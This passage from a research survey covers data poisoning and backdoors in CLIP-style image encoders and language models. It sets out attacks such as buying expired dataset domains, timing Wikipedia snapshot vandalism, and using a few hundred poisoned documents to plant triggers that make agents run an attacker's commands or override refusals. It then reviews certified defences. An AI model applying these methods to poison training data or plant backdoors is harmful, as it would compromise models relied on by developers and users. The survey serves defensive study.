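Experiments on a trusted extractor compare $\theta_{cc}$ with $\theta_{cp}$, while studies of poisoned encoders and poisoned language models mostly compare $\theta_{cc}$ with $\theta_{pc}$. If someone downloads an extractor of unknown origin and trains one head on clean data and another on poisoned data, they may think they are comparing $\theta_{cc}$ with $\theta_{cp}$. But if the extractor is poisoned, they are comparing $\theta_{pc}$ with $\theta_{pp}$.

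That comparison misses any damage the two models share. Let $s$ be the probability that a model gives the attacker's chosen output. The total effect of both poisonings is

$$s_{pp} - s_{cc} = (s_{pp} - s_{pc}) + (s_{pc} - s_{cc}).$$

Comparing two heads on the same poisoned extractor measures only the first bracket. It leaves the second unknown, because neither model has clean features.

In the earlier example, the base class has features 1, 2 and 3, the target's class has 7, 8 and 9, the target has 6, and the widest-margin threshold is 5. If poisoned pretraining moves the target's feature to 2 and changes nothing else, a head trained on clean data misclassifies the target. Adding a downstream poison with feature 6 moves the threshold to 6.5, and the target is still misclassified. Comparing the two heads, the experimenter therefore measures an effect of zero. Both heads also classify all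 six clean pictures correctly, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either.

Sometimes an attack works only if both the pretraining data and the downstream data are poisoned. If pretraining moves the target only to 5.2, a clean head still classifies it correctly. A downstream poison with feature 4 moves the threshold to 5.5, which changes the label of a target at 5.2 but wouldn't change the label of one at 6. Finding such an interaction requires all four models. This takes little extra compute when downstream training is light, because the four models share two pretraining runs.

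Even the clean pretraining data may only be assumed to be clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defences against backdoors, assumes this of its copy of Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, downloaded in January 2022. The assumption is reasonable for a trigger the experimenters invented themselves, since a stranger is unlikely to have planted the same one. It is weaker for a common behaviour such as favouring one company over another, where existing poison or ordinary bias could already affect $\theta_{cc}$.

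### Poisoning an image encoder

CLIP matches pictures with captions using an image extractor $f$ and a text extractor $g$. Training raises the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b)\rangle$ when caption $b$ belongs to picture $a$ and lowers it for mismatched pairs. A victim can then train a linear head on $f$, as with any other fixed features. The victim can also use zero-shot classification, which needs no head and labels a picture $x$ with the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose text vector is closest to $f(x)$.

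Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked a contrastive image-text model by adding the target picture to the pretraining data with captions that describe the wrong class. The attacker's budget normally rules this out, but nobody checks millions of captions from the web, so this simple attack becomes possible again.

Training can fit a false picture-caption pair by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's or the caption's vector towards the picture's, but only the first helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the same picture with many different captions, so that moving the picture's vector would be an easier way to fit the data than moving every caption's.

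Poisoning three of the three million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions caused zero-shot classification to give the target image the attacker's label 40% of the time. That label was picked at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a clean model would rarely have chosen it by chance. In a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned images succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor attack that poisoned 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, or 300 images, had a 50% success rate.

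Carlini and Terzis point out that earlier clean-label attacks needed to poison about 1% of the training data. This comparison exaggerates how fragile these encoders are, because the earlier attackers had to keep their labels plausible. An attacker who is allowed to mislabel the target can also poison an ordinary classifier without 500 subtly altered pictures.

Carlini and Terzis also tested poisoned pretraining with clean downstream data. They trained linear heads on the poisoned encoder's features for 50,000 ImageNet pictures that the attacker couldn't touch. In the targeted attack, the head was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. Clean downstream data didn't help because pretraining had already placed the target among pictures of the wrong class. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier was sometimes vulnerable when the head wasn't, and Carlini and Terzis don't explain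 why. Testing only one of these uses of an encoder may therefore give the wrong idea of how safe the other is.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, it began to weaken only above a million pairs. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on a network with one million parameters, worked inconsistently at five million, and worked every time at 30 million.

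### Getting poison into the dataset

Those experiments started with the poison already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could put it there. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it, even though the published list never changes.

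An estimated $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). To measure how often people still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, returned no pictures, and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys domains can't edit the captions, so they need pictures whose captions already mention the desired class. To test whether such pictures were enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is a rough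 estimate because it comes from one trained model and ten classes.

They also described an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia. Vandalism there usually disappears within minutes, but the site's official copies are made on a predictable schedule, and a bad edit made just before a page is copied stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. In Conceptual Captions, one domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, but the new owner was a speculator who served advertisements. This somewhat supports the assumption in *CleanCLIP*, at least for this kind of attack.

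The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks. But harmless edits also change a hash. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, and in the sample the researchers inspected, none of the changes looked malicious. A strict check would have discarded nearly half the dataset, although nobody had yet carried out the attack.

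### Automated curation in 2026

Datasets have since become too large to inspect by hand, and other neural networks now select their contents. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, compare three such pipelines. LAION uses CLIP to keep only web pictures that match their captions, and its largest dataset contains 5.85 billion pairs. DataComp supplies 12.8 billion candidate pairs, and researchers compete to choose the best subset. DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures alone, was trained on 142 million pictures that an earlier network picked from 1.2 billion for their resemblance to trusted collections such as ImageNet.

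A filter like LAION's should make the attack of Carlini and Terzis harder, because a picture of a dog with a caption about basketball gets a low matching score. It doesn't stop someone who buys an expired domain and swaps the picture after the filter has checked it. The filter is also a pretrained network, so if its own training data contained the poison, it could give a high score to the false pairs it should remove.

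Gupta and Passerone propose checking the finished dataset with a separate detector. They compute each picture's features with ImageBind, a large public encoder, and train a simple classifier to separate normal pictures from poisoned ones. Their best version made no mistakes on held-out pictures from the same collection as its training pictures, even when trained on only 100 pictures.

However, the "poisoned" pictures in this test are adversarial examples, with noise added to fool an already trained network. They cut one network's accuracy from 99.57% to 8.45%. Detecting them doesn't show whether training on them would harm a new model. A detector that looks for such noise would also miss an unaltered photograph with a false caption, the poison that worked in 2021. Checking the picture and the caption together seems more promising against that attack.

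Checking a downloaded encoder before use isn't enough either. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planted behaviour can stay dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

### Language models: a number rather than a percentage

Language models are trained in a similar way. During pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens of web text. Developers then fine-tune them on much smaller sets of instructions and good answers. Fine-tuning usually updates the whole model or small added components, so it differs from the fixed-feature setting, but the four combinations still apply.

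In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from random weights to test whether the attacker's budget should be measured as a percentage of the pretraining text, as researchers used to do. Measured that way, larger models seem safer, because they train on more text and an attacker could not write 0.1% of a huge corpus. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

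The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents for all the models, though it could still vary between them by a factor of two or so. The training runs with 500 poisoned documents provide finer evidence, because models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after training on about the same number of those documents.

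The same thing happened when the poison was in the downstream data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. They fitted the attack success rate with a formula in the number of poisons $\beta$ and the total number of fine-tuning examples $n$:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

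For 80% success, this formula gives about 30 poisons when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, an increase of only four for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be trusted far outside that range.

This is likely because a rare trigger phrase almost never appears in clean documents, so their gradients barely counteract the backdoor, however many clean documents there are. The linear case is similar, in that a head with more weights than examples could fit a poison along directions that no clean picture used.

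Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor within a single poisoned model by comparing its text with and without the trigger. For this behaviour, that is nearly as good as comparing it with a clean model, which would be unlikely to write gibberish after an arbitrary phrase. But this method can't detect damage that occurs whether or not the trigger is present. To check for such damage, they poisoned a copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and compared it with the original on standard tests. No score changed by more than one percentage point.

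### Clean training before and after the poison

Pythia's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in training. Souly and colleagues used these to test whether the timing of the poison matters, so they didn't have to pretrain a model for each case. They started from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run and trained each on up to ten batches made entirely of poisoned text. The poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger.

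All three versions learned the backdoor after about four batches, so a model that had already been trained on four times as much clean text was no better protected. Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than 250. Souly and colleagues also found that poisoned texts are less efficient when each batch contains more of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate training steps.

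Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The researchers trained the latest checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the first ten steps removed about as much as the next ninety. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Some clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by accident while leaving much of it in place.

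In fine-tuning, earlier clean data did offer some protection. Twenty poisoned examples could implant the Llama backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Training on clean examples after the poisoned ones also removed the backdoor more effectively than in pretraining, and 100,000 clean examples removed it almost completely.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. When the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, it almost never switched to German after the trigger. They meant this to simulate safety training, but they knew the backdoor involved German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose such well-suited examples.

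### Poisoned comments, measured against a clean model

A backdoor that produces gibberish is obvious when it works, but measuring whether poison has made a model slightly favour one company requires a clean model for comparison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) compares poisoned and clean models at five sizes.

The poison consisted of short questions and answers in the style of public web discussions, each favouring one member of a pair: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 such texts, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They used these 20 to check whether the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned every model on clean instructions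 and tested it again.

The table shows how often the models preferred the attacker's choice when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Clean, before instruction tuning | Poisoned, before | Clean, after | Poisoned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
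| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The smallest clean model preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time and the poisoned one 73.9%, so the poison's effect was 18.6 percentage points. Someone without the clean model might have assumed a 50% baseline and reported 23.9 points. After instruction tuning, the same assumption would have caused a larger error, giving 13.9 points when the real effect was 7.4.

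Instruction tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept 40% of its shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. This overall decline is clearer than any single figure. The exact figures for the large models are uncertain because each score is based on 60 test texts and reported without a margin of error. At 709 million parameters, for example, 0.1% poison left an effect of 0.9 points after tuning, while 0.01% left 2.7. That difference is probably noise, since more poison is unlikely to have done less harm.

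The results before tuning also fit the idea that the number of poisons matters more than the percentage. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage a larger model trained on more poison. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points with about 260,000 poisoned tokens (0.01% of its data), and the largest shifted by 11.2 points with about 520,000 (0.001%). With ten times as much poison, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 18.7 points. Unlike a rare trigger, Boeing and Airbus appear in plenty of clean text, so a lack of opposing examples can't fully explain why the number of poisons needed is nearly constant.

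Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an open training pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. They conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the data.

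That estimate is probably too low for this attack. The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. The 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model by 11.2 points would take roughly 10,000 comments, and at a 0.13% inclusion rate an attacker would have to try about eight million pages. Some sites also block automated posting in ways the estimate doesn't account for. A large bot operation might still manage it.

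### When clean post-training doesn't remove the poison

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned data was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared in the text it was reading.

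With a trigger that could occur in normal use, the attack success rate after all the clean training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. These figures count an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt produced the command. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

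$$1 - (1-p)^{32},$$

which reaches 92.7% when $p$ is only about 8%. If some prompts are more vulnerable than others, the average $p$ must be higher than that. One in 32 is a sensible standard for a harmful command, which needs to run only once, but the figures can't be compared directly with success rates from single attempts.

Hu and colleagues also trained clean models through the same pipeline and gave them the prompts with triggers. The clean models never produced the attacker's command, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Each clean model was trained once, whereas the main poisoned models were each trained with three random seeds. One clean run is enough for this comparison, since a model that has never seen the attacker's command has practically no chance of writing it. It is less adequate for measuring small differences in ability.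 After the final stage, the largest poisoned models got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time and the clean model 64.6%, a gap that could easily come from the seed.

The backdoor barely showed in the pretrained models, because they hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It appeared after the first round of clean fine-tuning, reaching 92.0% in the largest model, and two more rounds hardly changed it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed it.

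The two 2026 studies disagree about the effect of model size, and the amount of poison doesn't seem to be the reason. The largest model in the July study was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens at the 0.1% rate, and every model in the October study on about 100 million. The kind of behaviour planted is a more likely cause. Instruction tuning contains many balanced answers to ordinary questions, which may correct a general preference for one brand. Clean examples of an agent doing its job don't include the trigger, so they probably do little to remove the behaviour it sets off. Larger models may be better at learning both the balanced answers and the rare rule. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by planting both behaviours in the same models and tracking them through the same post-training.

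Earlier results were also mixed. Souly and colleagues cite work in which backdoors that produce gibberish mostly survived post-training, while those that bypass safety rules mostly didn't. Claims about whether post-training removes poison need to specify the behaviour and the model size.

### The cost of a clean run

Training a clean comparison model takes minutes for a head on fixed features, but requires another full pretraining run for a pretrained model. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU hours to train each model on Conceptual Captions, and 600 on the larger dataset. Their backdoor experiment alone, with 96 models, took about 10,000 GPU hours.

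Training language models takes more computation, and the amount grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it grows with the square of the model's size, so a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 470 times as much computation as one with 600 million. A careful experimenter would also repeat both the clean and the poisoned run with several seeds, which multiplies the total by the number of seeds.

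In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduce the number of training runs needed by combining many experiments in one. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and made ten unrelated changes to the data at once. One experiment planted backdoors and another inserted facts about invented people and places, while others added mathematics problems or answers to benchmark questions. Together the changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The clean model was the original OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had already published, so measuring all ten effects took only one new run of that size.

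The poisoning experiment repeated earlier work in which a trigger makes the model reveal the text of its prompt. As in the original study, the retrained model revealed significantly more of its prompts when the trigger was present. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions that were not part of any experiment, compared with 55.51% for the clean model, so the ten changes together hardly affected its general ability.

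The method assumes that the experiments don't influence one another. Let $Y_i^S$ be the result of experiment $i$ when the run contains the set $S$ of experiments. We want to know $Y_i^{\{i\}} - Y_i^{\varnothing}$, the effect of experiment $i$ alone, but the combined run gives $Y_i^{\text{all}} - Y_i^{\varnothing}$. The two have the same distribution if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

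for every set $T$ of other experiments, where the symbol means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so checking this condition directly would cost far more than running them separately.

Bordt and Pawelczyk instead test for interactions on a partly trained model before the main run. For each experiment $j$, they continue training the model for a few steps with about 1% of the data taken from that experiment, then measure the results of all ten experiments. The test can detect interactions. For example, training on the answers to one science benchmark raised the score on a harder version of it by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among the ten experiments, although the test didn't suit one experiment on memorisation.

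A short test could miss effects that build up over a full run. Testing the experiments one at a time could also miss an interaction that needs three of them, although Bordt and Pawelczyk partly cover this by also testing all ten together. They advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large share of the data. Two backdoors with different triggers could probably share a run, but poison favouring Boeing and poison favouring Airbus could not. An attack on overall accuracy would also need its own run, because it would change the result of every other experiment.

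A single combined run also has a single random seed, so chance variation in that run could affect several results at once. This matters little for a behaviour that a clean model never shows, but a shift from 51.3% to 54.0% can't be trusted without repeats. Repeating the combined experiment with three seeds would take six pretraining runs, including clean baselines, while ten separate experiments and their baselines would take 33.

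## Guarantees against poisoning and what they assume about the features

The experiments described so far test particular attacks. Even if all of them fail against a model, a better attack might succeed. A **certificate** rules out every attack within a budget at once. Let $F(D, x)$ be the label that input $x$ gets after the victim trains on dataset $D$. A certificate of size $r$ for $x$ is a proof that

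$$F(D', x) = F(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \le r,$$

where $|D \ominus D'|$ counts the examples that are in one dataset but not in the other. This is still a comparison between a clean model and a poisoned one, but it covers every poisoned dataset within the budget.

The builder doesn't need clean data to use a certificate. If an attacker has already made up to $r$ changes, the clean dataset is within $r$ changes of the one the builder has, so a model trained on the clean data would give $x$ the same label. That label may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data make mistakes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least a given size.

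For a backdoor, $x$ is the photograph with the trigger on it. The certificate ensures that the poisoned model labels that photograph as a clean model would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this helps only if the trigger doesn't already fool a clean model.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certificates of this kind against arbitrary added and removed examples. The builder splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains one network from scratch on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each picture is assigned to a part by the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by $k$. This depends only on the picture itself, so an attacker who adds a picture can't move others to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and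 Feizi sort the pictures in each part and fix the random seeds.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, 31 for "dog" and 19 for "parrot". Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so at most one network changes its vote. At worst it switches from "dog" to "parrot", which cuts the lead of 12 by two. After five such changes the vote is 26 to 24. After six it is 25 to 25, and the tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed numbering. The certificate is therefore 6 if "dog" comes first and 5 if "parrot" does. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, its size is

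$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Replacing a picture counts as two changes, because the original leaves one part and the altered version may enter another. So a certificate of 6 covers three altered pictures, and a certificate of 5 covers only two.

More parts allow larger certificates, up to about $k/2$, but leave each network with less data. On MNIST this lowers accuracy only slightly. With 3,000 parts of about 20 digits each, the vote was still 93% accurate, and half the test images had a correct label that would survive 509 changes. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small parts. With 50 parts of 1,000 images each, the vote was 70% accurate, and half the test images had a correct label that would survive nine changes.

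### When the voters share an extractor

Features learned elsewhere can make up for the small size of each voter's part of the training data. In a variant of their method, Levine and Feizi first trained one extractor on all the CIFAR-10 training pictures without their labels, then trained each voter as a linear head on the labels in its own part. The median certificate in the table is the number of changes after which half of all test images would still be classified correctly.

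| CIFAR-10 | 50 parts | 250 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks:** accuracy of one voter | 56% | 35% | 23% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 70% | 56% | 45% |
| Median certificate (added or removed pictures) | 9 | 5 | none |
| **Heads on shared features:** accuracy of one voter | 89% | 86% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| Median certificate (flipped labels) | 25 | 124 | 392 |

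The two kinds of certificate cover different attacks. When the voters share features, the certificate covers flipped labels but not altered pictures. Altering even one picture could change the extractor that every voter uses, which could turn a 31 to 19 vote into 0 to 50.

An extractor from another source avoids this particular problem, because the victim's pictures no longer affect the features. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) used a public CLIP encoder trained on 400 million captioned web pictures. They tested bagging, which trains each of 1,000 voters on a small random sample of the data and gives certificates that hold with 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, voters trained from scratch had a combined accuracy of 57% and an average certificate of about 21 changes. Linear heads on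 CLIP features reached 91%, with an average certificate of 359 changes.

Each version's average covers only the test images it classifies correctly. The CLIP average therefore includes many images that the other version got wrong. These are probably harder to certify, so the comparison may understate the gain. Classifying each image by the majority label of its nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space gave even larger certificates, averaging 929 changes, at 87% accuracy. One poison can enter many of the random samples in bagging, but it can affect at most two of an image's nearest neighbours.

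These certificates hold for every downstream dataset within the budget, but for only one set of pretraining data. Liu and colleagues assume that the encoder is clean and don't count its 400 million pairs when they compute the budget. That is a large assumption, since Carlini and Terzis's attack succeeded with three false captions among three million.

Updating every layer doesn't remove the assumption, because all the voters still start from the same pretrained weights. It also barely changed the certificates. On STL-10, a set of 5,000 labelled training photographs, the average certificate was 70.3 for heads on fixed features and 71.0 for fully fine-tuned networks. The heads took up about 22 megabytes of storage, and the fine-tuned networks took up 338 gigabytes.

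### Guarantees for a linear head

Fixed features also allow guarantees without a vote, because training a linear head is simple enough to analyse directly. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded the damage to overall accuracy. Their victim removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. Let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ poisons to $n$ clean examples, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of points that the outlier filter accepts. For any fixed weights $\theta$,

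$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c} \ell(\theta_p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta_p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_c} \ell(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(x,y;\theta).$$

The first inequality holds because losses are never negative, the second because $\theta_p$ minimizes the total loss, and the third because every poison has to pass the filter. The last expression doesn't depend on which poisons the attacker chose, so it bounds the damage from any choice. The researchers then look for the $\theta$ that makes it smallest. The bound is approximate because it assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter removes little useful clean data.

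The second inequality fails if training doesn't find the minimum. This isn't a problem for a head trained on fixed features, because its loss is convex. If the victim trains every layer, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the bound would no longer hold.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to Koh and Liang's dog and fish task, using the same Inception features. With a filter that knew the true centre of each class, they certified a test error of at most 10% even with 30% poison, and the strongest attack they found caused at most 4% error. A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison, and 30% poison shifted those estimates and raised the error from 1% to 22%. Koh and colleagues later built attacks to get past several filters of this type. A valid bound on overall error also doesn't guarantee that any particular photograph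 is classified correctly, since an attacker's target could be among the 10% that the model may get wrong.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) certified individual predictions on the same dog and fish task, but only against flipped labels. The features came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with all the dogs and fish removed, which avoids the earlier experiments' overlap between pretraining and downstream classes.

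Imagine flipping each training label at random with probability $q$, retraining the head, and repeating this many times. The smoothed classifier gives a test picture whichever label wins most often. If that label wins in a share $p$ of the runs, no attack that flips $r$ labels can change the result as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $q = 0.3$, a label that wins 99% of the runs is certified against four flips, while one that wins 90% is certified against only one. Raising $q$ increases the certificate for a given $p$, but it also makes the labels noisier, which lowers $p$.

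Fixed features make the repeated retraining unnecessary. For a linear head trained with squared error, the target's score is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues could therefore calculate a bound on $p$.

For the same head without random flips, and with a fixed penalty on large weights, one could find the worst attack exactly by flipping the most influential labels first. Suppose the target's score is 0.80, the threshold is 0.50, and the three most damaging flips lower the score by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. The score is 0.58 after two flips and 0.49 after three, so changing the prediction takes at least three flips.

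On the dog and fish task, attacks with at most 23 flips among 1,800 labels could change more than 99% of an ordinary head's predictions. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test pictures. On CIFAR-10, using features learned without labels, it kept 50% certified accuracy up to 175 flips. The proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because a flip leaves all the weights $\alpha_i$ unchanged, while an altered picture changes the features and so can change every weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their method covers these attacks, since altering a picture until its features no longer match its label is like changing the label.

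Gupta and colleagues assume less about the victim, who may train any linear classifier by any method. The exact number of flips needed is hard to compute, so they compute a lower bound instead. They split the dataset into small parts, find the minimum number of flips for each part, and add the minimums. The sum can't exceed the true number, because a classifier that fits the whole flipped dataset also fits each part of it.

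The bound assumes that the victim's classifier fits every training label, but a small correction removes this assumption. If the attacker flips $k$ labels and the trained classifier gets $e$ of the resulting labels wrong, the classifier disagrees with at most $k + e$ of the clean labels. The target is therefore safe whenever $k + e$ is below the lower bound.

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, certify a classifier built from CLIP features and ten labelled pictures for each of five classes. For every class, the classifier measures the distances from the test picture to the ten examples, discards the four largest and four smallest, and averages the other two. It also uses the distance between the test picture and the text vector for each class name. Altering three examples can shift the ranking of distances by at most three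 places, so the average stays within bounds the builder can compute. Altering five examples of one class leaves at least one altered distance in the average, and the certificate fails.

With three altered examples, certified accuracy was 96% on small photographs, 92% on ImageNet pictures and 84% on birds. Each figure comes from 50 test pictures. Partition voting on the same features reached 60% to 66%. With five altered examples, certified accuracy fell to zero for every method that lets the attacker alter them arbitrarily. Two variants of the classifier that assume only slight changes to each picture still had certified accuracy between 6% and 62%.

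### What the guarantees cover

| Guarantee | What the attacker may change | What the guarantee protects | What must be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, separate networks | any training examples | one prediction | nothing |
| Levine and Feizi, shared features | labels | one prediction | all training pictures |
| Liu and colleagues | any downstream examples | one prediction | CLIP's pretraining data |
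| Steinhardt and colleagues, dogs and fish | added examples that pass the filter | overall loss, approximately | Inception's pretraining data |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | labels | one prediction | features and training pictures |
| Gupta and colleagues | labels | one prediction | features |
| Lai and colleagues | any of the few labelled examples | one prediction | CLIP's pretraining data |

Budgets in different rows aren't directly comparable. Lai and colleagues count an altered picture as one change, while Levine and Feizi count it as two.

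Voting requires the builder to deploy many models in place of one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead certifies a given model and training algorithm. Methods of this type calculate the range of parameters that an attacker could produce after each training step, and that range can become too wide to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loose bounds by writing the whole training run and the final test as one optimization problem. So far this works only for small linear models. The certificates assume particular starting weights and a particular order of examples. If the starting weights came from a pretrained network, such a certificate would take them as given, so it too would not cover the pretraining data.

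In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend voting to language models by having the voters choose each token in turn. They distinguish guarantees against any change in the output from guarantees against a specific harmful output. In the 31 to 19 vote, six changed votes might overturn the winner, but a third option that started with no votes would need 17 or 18 changed votes to win, depending on how ties are broken. They certified an agent's tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. The method is slow because every voter has to run for each token. Updating only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The certificates apply only to data used after pretraining, so they don't cover backdoors planted during pretraining.

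### Are the budgets too small?

Partition voting with separate networks certified half the test images against only nine changes to the training data, which doesn't rule out an attack with hundreds of poisons. Gradient matching, for example, typically alters 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. Voting was also only 70% accurate, compared with 95% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It may still help beyond the certified budget. Ghitu and Wicker found that it cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

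Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, reply that small budgets may be unavoidable. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a target reliably, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisons in a training set of size $N$. With that many poisons, a random sample of $n$ examples contains one poison on average. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the builder uses the best learner, because the data can fill $N/n$ parts with the $n$ examples that learner needs. They prove the conjecture for several simple problems but not in general.

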